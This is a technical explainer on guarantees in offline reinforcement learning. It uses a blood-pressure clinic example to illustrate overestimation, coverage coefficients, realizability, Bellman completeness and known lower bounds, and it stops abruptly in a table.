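# Optimality and safety guarantees in offline reinforcement learning

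## What offline reinforcement learning promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new situation. The aim is to find a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. Usually the program finds this rule by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed log of decisions that others made earlier and their results. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare the log to the training set in supervised learning. The program learns from the log, and the rule is used only after training ends.

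Doctors at a clinic that treats high blood pressure see each patient once a month, note whether the pressure is under control and write a prescription. The clinic has records of many thousands of these visits and would like a better prescribing rule, but it may not experiment on patients to find one. Levine and colleagues say that letting a half-trained rule make real treatment decisions is out of the question. A simulator would also be difficult to build. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that where patients are part of the environment, an accurate simulation would have to reproduce human biology and psychology. The clinic therefore has to learn the rule from the records it already has.

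### States, policies and values

The *state* s is what the doctor knows at a visit, here simply whether the patient's pressure is controlled or uncontrolled. The *action* a is the prescription: keep the present drug, raise the dose, or switch to another drug. The *reward* r is 1 for a month that begins with controlled pressure and 0 for any other month. Chance enters into what happens next, and the standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of next month's state depend only on this month's state and action. A *policy* π gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Its *return* is the total reward that a patient can expect under it, with later months counting for less:

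J(π) = E_π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy, written π*, has the highest return of all.

To compare single prescriptions one needs the *value function* Q^π(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The *Bellman equation* ties each value to the values one step later, where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π takes there:

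Q^π(s,a) = E[r + γQ^π(s′,a′)]

Suppose current practice keeps the drug for controlled patients, 90% of whom are still controlled a month later, and raises the dose for uncontrolled ones, half of whom come under control. Write x for the value of keeping the drug in the controlled state and y for the value of raising the dose in the uncontrolled one. With γ = 0.9 the Bellman equation becomes x = 1 + 0.9(0.9x + 0.1y) and y = 0.9(0.5x + 0.5y), which gives x ≈ 8.59 and y ≈ 7.03. (A patient who stayed controlled for ever would score 10.) The optimal policy's value function Q* obeys the same kind of equation, except that the best next action takes the place of the policy's own:

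Q*(s,a) = E[r + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)]

Whoever knows Q* can act optimally by choosing the highest-valued action in every state.

Three more symbols describe the data. The *behaviour policy* π_b is the policy that produced the log, in this case current practice; in comparisons with a new policy it goes by the name of *baseline*. The *data distribution* μ(s,a) is the share of the log's records that show action a in state s. The *occupancy* d^π(s,a) is the share of time that π would spend on that pair if it were run, again with later months discounted:

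d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a)

A policy's return is its average reward under d^π, divided by 1 − γ. For a patient who arrives uncontrolled, current practice has a return of 7.03, so controlled months make up 70% of its occupancy. The log contains rewards collected under μ, but a new policy's return depends on d^π. Theorists measure the mismatch by the largest ratio of d^π to μ, called the concentrability C(π).

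Researchers worked on this problem for years under the name batch reinforcement learning. In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) reduced it to a series of ordinary regressions on records of the form (state, action, reward, next state). The procedure starts from any guess Q̂, computes r + γ max_a′ Q̂(s′,a′) for every record, fits a new Q̂ to those targets and repeats. Ernst and colleagues named it fitted Q iteration in the 2005 paper, though the idea came from an earlier one. Many early methods assumed a log of uniformly random actions, which no clinic has. In *Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2012) described the goal as a policy that "satisfies or optimizes a performance criterion", which already included both kinds of promise. Levine and colleagues preferred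 "offline" because "batch" also means a portion of data that an algorithm processes before fetching the next.

### What no record shows

Nobody at the clinic has ever switched the drug of an uncontrolled patient, so the log provides no information about p, the fraction of such patients who would come under control after a switch. If current practice resumed after one switch, the Bellman equation would put the value of switching at 0.9(8.59p + 7.03(1 − p)), which ranges from 6.33 at p = 0 to 7.73 at p = 1. The value of raising the dose, 7.03, lies within this range, so switching could be better or worse. A clinic where switching is excellent and one where it is useless would produce exactly the same records under current practice, so a method that uses only the records has to recommend the same action for both.

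Levine and colleagues call such questions counterfactual queries and regard them as the core of the problem, since a policy can only outperform the logged behaviour by acting differently. Statisticians often correct a mismatch between sample and target by giving more weight to under-represented cases. This works for a treatment that few patients received but, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes, fails if no patients received it, because there are no cases to reweight.

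A neural network fitted to the other prescriptions will nonetheless assign a value to the untried switch, because it assigns one to every input, including those far from its data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018).

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Errors in both directions would do limited harm if the learner averaged over them. It takes a maximum instead. Let the estimates Q̂(s,a) be right on average over possible logs. In every log, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for the treatment that is truly best. Taking averages on both sides gives

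E[max_a Q̂(s,a)] ≥ max_a Q(s,a)

*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Jensen's inequality to show that even unbiased noise produces overestimates.

Suppose m treatments have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error distributed uniformly between −e and e. The chance that all m errors fall below a level z is ((z + e)/2e)^m, so the largest estimate is too high by e(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. This is a third of e for two treatments and 82% of e for ten. Thrun and Schwartz published the formula in 1993. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) added a lower bound that does not assume the errors are random. If the true values are equal, the errors sum to zero and their mean square is C > 0, then the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With two treatments, for example, the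 errors must be +√C and −√C, and the learner picks the treatment with error +√C.

In a real log the errors are also uneven, and this matters more because choosing the drug with the highest average score tends to favor the least tested one. For example, ten drugs might be equally good, with outcome scores that vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points. Nine drugs have 400 records each, so their averages are typically off by half a point. The tenth has four records, so its average is typically off by 5 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the tenth drug has the highest average in about 44% of logs, compared with 10% if all the drugs had the same number of records. When it does rank first, its average overstates its true score by about 4.5 points on average.

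Fitted Q iteration then uses the inflated maximum in the next round of targets. Suppose the true values are equal and each round adds new errors whose maximum is β too high on average. The average overestimate b converges to the solution of b = γ(b + β), which is γβ/(1 − γ), or 19β when γ = 0.95. Estimates for well-documented treatments also rise, because their targets include the inflated values of possible next steps.

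A learner that can act can correct an overestimate by prescribing the overrated drug, seeing ordinary results and lowering the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that overestimation can be useful there, because it steers the learner towards what it knows least about. An offline learner gets no new records, so it cannot correct the estimate this way. Changes to the algorithm can partly help. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) revisits the idea of choosing the action with one value function and evaluating it with another, so that the same error does not affect both steps. This reduces the bias but adds no information about a treatment that is missing from the log.

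Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much worse an algorithm can perform without feedback on its own actions. They trained two copies of one algorithm side by side to control a simulated hopping robot. Only one copy acted, and both learned from the million steps it recorded. The copy that did not act did far worse in every trial. When the researchers supplied a million steps from an expert controller instead, the learner soon began choosing actions unlike the expert's, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task.

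Overestimation explains only part of the failure. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the paired design on 57 Atari games, with agents that already used the two-function correction. The passive agent generally played much worse than the active one, yet its values were strongly inflated in only about 12 games. When the researchers gave it the active agent's learning targets, the inflation disappeared, but the passive agent still did not learn to play well in any but the easiest games. They conclude that feeding estimates back into targets amplifies the failure, which they attribute to a flexible function filling gaps in fixed data with wrong values. In the clinic, a method that only lowered all its estimates to a plausible level could therefore still rank the rarely used drugs wrongly.

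### Three guarantees

Given these hazards, a method's good average record on test problems gives little assurance to a clinic with a single log. Theorists instead offer guarantees about the policy π that the method returns, and three kinds are in common use.

*Near-optimality* bounds the regret, the distance from the best possible policy:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) takes this as the goal of offline policy learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the general name for such statements, "probably approximately correct", where ε is the allowed shortfall from the best policy and δ is the maximum probability of exceeding it. In the standard reading, this probability refers to the randomness in the logged data. If many identical clinics each collected records in the same way and ran the same method with δ = 0.05,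 at most one in twenty, in the long run, would end up with a policy more than ε below the best.

The word *safety* covers several things in this literature. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call it overloaded and list meanings that range from hazardous exploration to whether an operator can interrupt the system. Their own concern is *safe policy improvement*, which compares the new policy with current practice:

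J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ

The slack ζ is the loss the clinic is willing to risk. Laroche and colleagues first state the condition in a Bayesian form, with the probability taken over the environments that remain plausible given the log. A copy of current practice satisfies either form with zero slack, so the guarantee is useful only if the method also searches for a better policy. Laroche and colleagues therefore maximise expected performance subject to the condition.

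Near-optimality implies safe improvement. The best policy is at least as good as the baseline, so a policy within ε of the best is at most ε worse than the baseline. This is of little practical use when near-optimality cannot be guaranteed. Laroche and colleagues give a number of records per state-action pair that is sufficient for near-optimality. For a clinic with ten states, four treatments, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε equal to a tenth of the largest possible return, that number is about 1.1 million. Safe improvement does not imply near-optimality, because a policy can be no worse than a poor baseline and still be far from the best.

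The other common meaning of safety is a *limit on harm*. Alongside the reward, each step carries a cost c, say 1 for a severe fainting episode and 0 otherwise, and the requirement is

J_c(π) = E_π[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ κ

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the task as finding the highest return among policies that respect the limit, using undiscounted sums over a fixed number of steps. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common variant that also restricts how far the new policy may depart from π_b. Without discounting, κ = 0.02 would allow an average of two episodes per hundred patients, even if they all occurred in the oldest patients. The limit is also independent of the baseline. If current practice already exceeds κ, a policy can improve on it and still exceed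 the limit. A policy can also stay well within κ but control fewer patients' blood pressure than the doctors do now. Because the clinic can only estimate the expected cost from its log, a guarantee that the limit holds needs its own probability 1 − δ.

### What stands before the "then"

Each of these guarantees depends on assumptions about the log, the environment and usually the functions that the learner can represent. Che tabulates nine combinations of assumptions for near-optimality. Under four of them, some method succeeds with a manageable amount of data, and under the other five, no method can do so in every case. Steier warns against using a guarantee without its conditions, for example by applying a bound for problems that are linear in known features to the features of an arbitrary neural network.

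The definition of the state includes an easily overlooked assumption that the records contain every factor that influenced both the doctors' choice of drug and the patient's outcome. Suppose doctors tend to give a gentler drug to patients who look frail, but the records don't include frailty. The drug's recorded outcomes will then be poor even if it is the best choice for everybody. As the log grows, a confidence interval computed from those records will shrink around the wrong number, and the clinic will receive its policy with the same ε and δ as if the assumption had held.

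## What the data must contain before a policy can be called optimal

How much we can learn about a new policy π from logged data depends on the concentrability C(π), the largest ratio of d^π(s,a) to μ(s,a). Nearly every near-optimality guarantee in offline reinforcement learning contains this number or a related quantity, usually as a multiplier on the amount of data needed. Jiang and Xie derive its role in three steps.

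### From errors in the log to an error in the return

Let f be any function that someone proposes as an estimate of Q^π. Nobody can compare f with the unknown Q^π directly, but one can ask how well f satisfies the Bellman equation. The *Bellman error* is the amount by which it misses:

b(s,a) = f(s,a) − E[r + γf(s′,a′)]

The function f also predicts a return for π, written Ĵ(π), which is its average value at a patient's first visit. The derivation begins with an exact identity:

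Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E_{d^π}[b(s,a)] / (1 − γ)

We can prove the identity by averaging the Bellman error over all time steps with the weights (1 − γ)γ^t that define d^π. Step t subtracts (1 − γ)γ^(t+1) times f at step t + 1, and step t + 1 adds the same quantity back. Every f term therefore cancels except the one at the first step, which leaves (1 − γ)Ĵ(π). Subtracting the rewards, which add up to (1 − γ)J(π), and dividing by 1 − γ gives the identity.

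The clinic's current practice provides a check. Its true values are 8.59 for keeping the drug in the controlled state and 7.03 for raising the dose in the uncontrolled state. Suppose f has the first value right but puts the second at 8.00. The Bellman errors are then −0.09 for keeping and +0.53 for raising. Keeping has an error even though its value is correct, because its target includes the wrong value for raising. A patient who arrives uncontrolled spends 70% of the discounted time in the controlled state, so the average error is 0.097. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 0.97, which is how much f overstates the return.

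For a new policy the clinic cannot compute this average, because it has no records drawn from d^π. It can only make the Bellman errors small on the records it has. Jiang and Xie show that, with n independent records and a finite set F of candidate functions, a suitable fitting method achieves

√(E_μ[b²]) ≲ V_max √(log(|F|/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The sign ≲ leaves out a constant factor, and V_max is the largest possible return, R_max/(1 − γ) for rewards between 0 and R_max. The size of F enters because the fit has to be reliable for all candidates at once. The result also needs Bellman completeness, a condition on F that the next section takes up.

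What remains is to get from μ to d^π. By the definition of concentrability, d^π(s,a) is at most C(π)μ(s,a) for every pair. A squared error is never negative, so its average under d^π is at most C(π) times its average under μ. An average is also never larger than the root of the average square. Together these facts give

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) √(C(π) log(|F|/δ)/n)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, returns range from 0 to 100 and the factor in front of the square root is 10,000. If C(π) = 10 and the log term is 20, which corresponds to about 24 million candidate functions at δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ records to bring the error down to 1 point, ignoring constants. A hospital network that recorded 10,000 visits a day would take about 5,500 years to collect that many.

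Much of that number comes from the long horizon. At γ = 0.9, the same relative accuracy, 1% of the scale, takes 2 × 10⁸ records. The number also depends on the fitting method. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for fitted Q iteration in which 1/(1 − γ) appears to the fourth power, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ records with the numbers above. These figures suffice in the worst case, and a particular problem may need far fewer records. The number of records required by the bound grows in proportion to C(π), and when C(π) is infinite the bound gives no guarantee.

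The derivation also shows why a learner should work with states. A learner can estimate a return without them by weighting each logged action sequence by its probability under π divided by its probability under π_b. Jiang and Xie consider a problem with one state and two actions, in which π_b chooses each action with probability 1/2. For a policy π that always picks the same action, the largest weight doubles with every step and reaches 1,024 after ten steps. But C(π) stays at 2 however long the problem lasts, because every sequence passes through the same state.

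### Covering a policy that nobody has chosen yet

The bound applies to a policy fixed in advance. A learner that simply maximises estimates the return of every candidate policy and outputs the one with the highest estimate, π̂. Its regret splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy has a higher estimate than π̂. The learner underestimates the best policy by J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), which is small if the log covers π*, a reasonable requirement. But it overestimates its own choice by Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), which is small only if the log also covers π̂, and π̂ depends on the random errors in the log. Maximisation favours policies that the log covers poorly, as it favoured the least tested of ten equally good drugs. The safe course is to require coverage of every policy that the learner might output, which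 is called *all-policy coverage*. The guarantee then contains the maximum of C(π) over all of these policies. Jiang and Xie obtain the same requirement for fitted Q iteration.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (Mao, 2023) gives a small example in which covering π* is not enough. From the starting state, going right leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Going left leads to a junction, where going left again leads to a state that gives a reward of 1/γ per step forever, and going right gives no reward. Both rewarding routes have a return of γ/(1 − γ), or 9 when γ = 0.9. The data cover the starting state and the state to its right, so they cover an optimal policy completely. A learner that knows the exact optimal values in those two states finds that left and right are equally good at the start, so it may go left. It has no data at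 the junction, so it may then go right and end with a return of 0. Some guarantees rule out such ties by assuming that the best action in every state is better than the others by a clear margin.

All-policy coverage can also fail in problems that look easy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) describes a choice between two options in which the log has plenty of records of the good one. It points out that the theoretical bound still depends on how well the log covers policies that choose the bad one. If 99.9% of patients received the good drug, the policy of always giving the other drug has C(π) = 1,000, and the guarantee requires a hundred times as many records as it would if C(π) were 10. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) still assumes all-policy coverage, in the form that the data distribution dominates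 the distributions of all policies.

### A tree with 1,024 paths

Collecting a better log might solve the problem, and Chen and Jiang examine how good a log can be. They call a distribution over state-action pairs *admissible* if some policy produces it after some number of steps, where the policy may change from step to step. Their version of all-policy coverage, which they trace to a 2003 paper by Munos, requires a single constant C that bounds the ratio of every admissible distribution to the data distribution μ.

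In a problem with ten steps and two actions at each step, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the states form a tree with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. For each path, some policy always follows it. There are 1,024 state-action pairs at the tenth step, and their shares of the tenth-step records add up to 1, so at least one pair has a share of 1/1,024 or less. The policy that ends at this pair visits it with probability 1, so its ratio is at least 1,024. This lower bound applies to any log, and a log that spreads its tenth-step records evenly achieves exactly 1,024.

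This comparison treats each step separately, as the analysis of fitted Q iteration does. Pooling the ten steps lowers the best possible figure to about 205, because each policy spends only a tenth of its time on the last step. Both figures grow exponentially with the number of steps, and with thirty steps the step-by-step figure passes one billion.

*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) gives a general formula for the best achievable figure, called *coverability*. For each step, the formula takes the highest probability with which any policy can reach each state-action pair and adds these probabilities over all pairs. Coverability is the largest of these sums. In the tree, each of the 1,024 final pairs contributes 1, so the sum at the last step is 1,024. The sum stays small in a problem where all policies end up in much the same places.

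Many processes are of this kind. In a *low-rank* process the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)ψ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a)ψ_d(s′)

with a small number d of terms. After the first step, the state distribution of every policy is then a combination of the same d functions ψ. It is possible to pick d policies such that the distribution of any other policy is a combination of theirs with coefficients between −1 and 1. Such a combination is nowhere larger than the sum of the d distributions, which is d times their average. A log that follows this average and picks actions uniformly at random therefore covers every policy with a ratio of at most d times the number of actions. With d = 5 and two actions the limit is 10, no matter how many states there are.

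In 2020, *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* described low rank as the only general structure known to make all-policy coverage possible. Xie and colleagues have since shown that rich observations, such as the pixels of a video game whose underlying state is simple, do not harm coverability, and neither does background variation that the actions do not influence.

This matters for the clinic because the natural remedy for unrecorded factors such as frailty is to add more to the state. Adding the weather doesn't change coverability, since no prescription affects the weather, but adding the complete list of past prescriptions turns the process into a tree, because two patients with different treatment histories never share a state again.

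The clinic has only the log its doctors produced, even when a good log could exist. To build one for a low-rank process, someone who knows the process would have to choose the d policies and run them on patients. Che mentions the other obvious design, a uniform spread over all state-action pairs. It covers every policy, but in a game like Go, where some policy can reach almost any position, the coefficient grows with the number of positions.

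### Weaker conditions

The simplest way to require less of the data is to cover one comparison policy, usually the optimal one, instead of every policy. This condition, *single-policy coverage*, requires C(π) to be finite only for that policy. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses C(π*) to place logs on a scale. C(π*) equals 1 when an optimal policy produced the log, and copying the recorded decisions is then sensible. If every state-action pair has a share of at least μ_min in the log, C(π*) is at most 1/μ_min. Logs from ordinary practice lie in between.

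In the tree, if the doctors take the better action 90% of the time at every step, the best path makes up 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the log, so C(π*) is 2.9. The path with the worse action at every step makes up one ten-billionth of the log, so the all-policy coefficient is ten billion. Plain maximisation cannot use the smaller coefficient, for the reason Mao's example illustrates, but algorithms that rank policies by a lower confidence bound can. Single-policy coverage has become a standard assumption for such methods, and *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) still relies on it.

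A further relaxation replaces the largest ratio by an average. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality directly to the average Bellman error under d^π produces the same bound as before, with C(π) replaced by the second moment of the ratio:

E_μ[(d^π/μ)²] = E_{d^π}[d^π/μ]

The right-hand side is the average ratio over the pairs that π would visit, so it cannot exceed the maximum. It can be much smaller. If a policy would spend 0.1% of its time on a pair that makes up only a millionth of the log, and otherwise matches the log closely, that pair makes C(π) 1,000. The second moment is only about 2, because the ratio of 1,000 has a weight of 0.001 in the average. By this measure, the policy needs about 500 times fewer records.

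Both measures become infinite when π uses a pair that is missing from the log. *Feature coverage* can survive even that, provided that the learner's functions have a known structure. Let values and Bellman errors be linear in a vector of features φ(s,a), and let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the log. Jiang and Xie show that the coefficient

E_{d^π}[φ]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ E_{d^π}[φ]

can then take the place of C(π). It is finite as long as the log contains some variation in the direction of π's average features.

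Ignoring the state, suppose the value is a straight-line function of the dose, and half of the patients received 10 mg and half 30 mg. A policy that always prescribes 20 mg has an infinite C(π) because no patient in the data received that dose. Its feature coefficient is 1, the same as for the policy that produced the data. A policy that always prescribes 60 mg has a feature coefficient of 17, so a reliable estimate of its value needs 17 times as many records as for the 20 mg policy.

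All of this assumes that the straight-line model is correct. If 60 mg is toxic, the coefficient is still 17, but the estimate is wrong. A smaller limitation is that the coefficient for average features guarantees only an accurate estimate of the overall return. If the clinic also wants accurate values for each state, the log must cover every feature direction that π uses.

Che presents a stricter form of the condition, in which the log must show variation in every feature direction, whether or not the policy uses it. The clinic can calculate this variation from the log and the features alone. However, if each state-action pair has its own feature, the condition requires a minimum share of the log for every pair, and with ten states and four treatments the smallest share cannot exceed 1/40.

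For nonlinear function classes, one can compare the candidate functions' Bellman errors under d^π and μ, which tests the mismatch only where it can affect the learner. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) mentions this option but keeps the classical ratio for simplicity. Another coefficient averages over the environments that remain plausible given the log, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves that it never exceeds its worst-case counterpart.

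### Why the log cannot certify its own coverage

In a one-step problem, the clinic can calculate C(π) before trusting a guarantee. If 2% of patients received a drug, the policy of giving it to everybody has a C(π) of 50. With several steps, the ratio contains d^π, the time that patients would spend in each state under the new policy, which depends on how they respond to treatment. Jiang and Xie therefore describe C(π) as generally inaccessible. Steier notes that C(π*) is even harder to calculate because the optimal policy is unknown.

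A clinic can tell from its log when an action is missing. If no uncontrolled patient ever switched drugs, any policy that switches such patients has an infinite C(π). The consequences of rare actions are harder to see, so the estimate of coverage is least reliable for actions that the log contains only a few times. Suppose ten patients in the log switched, and switching causes a severe allergic reaction in 5% of cases. About 60% of such logs contain no patient with the reaction. A clinic with one of these logs would estimate that switching leads only to familiar states, and would wrongly conclude that its coverage is finite.

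Steier suggests substitutes, including estimated density ratios and the effective sample size behind an estimate, and advises against deploying a new policy when they look poor. These measures can expose a bad log, but they can't give the clinic a reliable value for the error bound, because the calculation leaves out states the clinic has never seen.

### What an infinite coefficient does and does not rule out

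Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes that no algorithm can guarantee a result better than the behaviour policy if missing data make C(π*) infinite, and attributes this to Rashidinejad and colleagues. Steier, in another recent survey, likewise calls consistent policy improvement impossible from the data alone in that case.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the distance from the optimal policy when C(π*) is finite. The lower bound grows with C(π*), which supports the view that near-optimality becomes unattainable in the worst case as coverage of the optimal policy disappears. It does not compare the learned policy with the behaviour policy. In a footnote, they add that the analysis works for any comparison policy, so it could also apply to one that is better than current practice but not optimal.

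A small change to the clinic example gives a counterexample. Suppose the doctors raise the dose for half of the uncontrolled patients and leave treatment unchanged for the other half. Within a month, 50% of the first group and 20% of the second come under control. The doctors never switch a patient's drug, although switching is the best choice and would bring 60% under control. The log therefore lacks an action that the optimal policy uses, so C(π*) is infinite. For a patient who arrives uncontrolled, the return is 6.24 under current practice, 7.03 if the doctors raise the dose for every uncontrolled patient, and 7.40 under the optimal policy. The log covers the policy of always raising the dose well, and with enough records the clinic can establish that this policy beats current practice.

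The surveys' conclusion holds for the original clinic, whose doctors made only one choice in each state. Whether improvement is possible depends on whether the log covers some policy better than the current one. C(π*) cannot determine this, because it is infinite in both clinics if switching is the best choice.

A policy can also be near-optimal when C(π*) is infinite. Suppose the optimal policy would lead one patient in 10,000 into a complication that the log does not contain. The ratio for that state divides by zero, so C(π*) is infinite. But a policy that matches π* for all other patients and earns no reward for this one falls short of the optimal value by at most V_max/10,000. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, that is 0.001 out of a maximum of 10.

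*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves this observation for logs with arbitrary coverage. The error bound has a part that shrinks with more data and a fixed part. The fixed part equals the total reward that the optimal policy collects in places the log does not reach, and is zero when the log covers the optimal policy. The proof replaces those places with artificial states, so that the learner is compared with the best policy the data support.

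The small loss in the example likewise depends on how a method treats the gap in the data. Assigning the complication the lowest possible value keeps the loss small, because only one patient in 10,000 loses some benefit. A method that extrapolates a high value for the complication can lose far more.

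## What the learner must be able to represent, and where guarantees are impossible

If the clinic's state is only "controlled" or "uncontrolled", good coverage is enough. The learner can estimate the reward and the probability of each next state separately for every prescription, then compute the best policy from these estimates. A realistic state also includes age, weight, kidney function and other drugs. A record with a hundred yes-or-no entries has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible values. A log may hardly ever contain the same state twice, even if it covers every policy, because C(π) compares probabilities and not counts. The learner therefore has to apply what it learns from one patient to similar patients, which it does by considering only a set F of candidate functions, such as linear functions of the entries or neural networks of a certain size.

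*Realizability* means that F contains the true value function, which is Q* for a learner that wants the optimal policy and Q^π for one that evaluates π. Some theorems assume *all-policy realizability*, which means that F contains Q^π for every policy. *Bellman completeness* concerns the Bellman update T, which turns a function f into

(Tf)(s,a) = E[r + γ max_a′ f(s′,a′)]

When the learner evaluates a fixed policy, the value of that policy's next action replaces the maximum. F is complete if Tf belongs to F for every f in F.

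In ordinary regression, realizability and good coverage of the inputs are enough. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that they are not enough for offline reinforcement learning, and later work has confirmed this.

### A correct class with one parameter

Jiang and Xie point to an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1996. Its simplest form has two states and no choices. The first state always leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so the true value is 0 in both states. Each candidate function has value w in the first state and 2w in the second. The candidate with w = 0 is correct, so realizability holds. Suppose the log has infinitely many records, half from each state. With γ = 0.9, a process that starts in the first state spends 90% of its discounted time in the second, so C(π) is only 1.8.

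Fitted-Q evaluation is fitted Q iteration for a fixed policy. If it starts from w = 1, its estimates for the two states are 1 and 2. Both states lead to the second state, so both targets are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. No candidate has the value 1.8 in both states, so the best fit is the w that minimises (w − 1.8)² + (2w − 1.8)², which is 1.08. Every further round multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 rounds it is about 2,200. For a general discount factor γ, each round multiplies w by 6γ/5, so the estimates grow without limit whenever γ exceeds 5/6.

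Completeness fails here because the Bellman update turns the pair of values (1, 2) into (1.8, 1.8), which is not in F. A smaller class containing only the zero function would be complete, as would a larger one containing every pair of values, and fitted-Q evaluation finds the right answer with either. Enlarging a class can therefore break completeness, though it never breaks realizability. A richer class can only bring the best candidate closer to the truth in ordinary regression, but a team whose network fails in offline reinforcement learning can't conclude that a larger network would do better. This is one reason selecting among value functions is difficult.

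An obvious alternative is to avoid repeated fitting and pick the function with the smallest squared Bellman error. In the two-state example this works. The sum of squared errors is (w − 1.8w)² + (2w − 1.8w)² = 0.68w², which is smallest at w = 0. But when chance decides the next state, the squared difference that a learner can compute from its records has an extra term:

E[(f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,a′))²] = E[b(s,a)²] + E[Var(r + γf(s′,a′) | s,a)]

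Here b is the Bellman error. The variance depends on f, so minimising the whole expression favours functions that give similar values to all possible next states, even if those values are wrong. To measure b² alone, the learner would need two independent next states from the same state and action. A simulator can provide them, but only one next state can be observed for a patient each month. The usual remedy is to estimate the variance with a second class G and subtract it. This works if G contains Tf for every f in F, which is the completeness condition again when G is F itself.

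### Errors that grow with every step

To show that no algorithm can manage without completeness, theorists construct environments that call for different decisions but produce logs that are almost impossible to tell apart. The resulting lower bound on the number of records needed applies to every algorithm.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that every policy's value function is linear in d known features and that the logged data vary equally in all feature directions, which is the best possible feature coverage. They prove that evaluating any policy to within a constant error can still take on the order of (d/2)^H records, where H is the number of steps.

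With d = 20, the construction has ten ordinary states and one special state at each step. One action leads from every ordinary state to the next step's special state. The log contains only ordinary states, whose reward is zero until the last step, when it is +1 or −1 at random. The average final reward is either 0 or a tiny amount r₀, and the learner must determine which.

The features of the special state make its value √10 times the value of taking that action in an ordinary state. Since the action leads to the next special state, the value grows by a factor of √10 for each step back from the end. With ten steps, an average final reward of r₀ = 10⁻⁵ makes the first special state worth 1, while an average of 0 makes it worth 0. To detect an average of 10⁻⁵ in rewards of ±1, the learner needs about 10¹⁰ records. (The special states also pay rewards that make the linear relation exact, but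 no record shows them.)

The same problem prevents a learner from finding a good policy. Wang and colleagues add an initial choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the chain, which is worth either 0 or 1.

Each extrapolation in this example is harmless on its own, like estimating the effect of 20 mg from patients who received 10 mg or 30 mg, but repeating it causes the damage. With completeness, a modest number of records would be enough, because the learner could control the Bellman error directly. Without completeness, Wang and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the standard least-squares method only if the log stays close to what the policy would do. C(π) is infinite in this example because the special states are missing from the log, and the theorem does not establish whether a small C(π) would help.

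### Records of patients who never come

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues closed this gap in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). In their construction, the log covers every policy with a ratio of at most 16, and F has just two functions, one of which is the value function of every policy. They prove that any algorithm with fewer than about |S|^(1/3) records, where |S| is the number of states, loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return in some of their environments. If a state consists of a hundred yes-or-no entries about a patient, this threshold is about 10¹⁰ records.

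The learner chooses once between two treatments. The familiar one has a known value of 3/8, ignoring discounting. The new one leads to one of many conditions, from which the patient recovers with an unknown probability α. The new treatment is better if α is 1/2 and worse if α is 1/4.

The difficulty is that the log also includes conditions that no treatment at this clinic can produce, as it might if someone had added records from another hospital. Patients in those conditions either fail to recover or reach an outcome Z, and no record shows what Z is worth. The two kinds of environment differ as follows:

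| | α = 1/4 | α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
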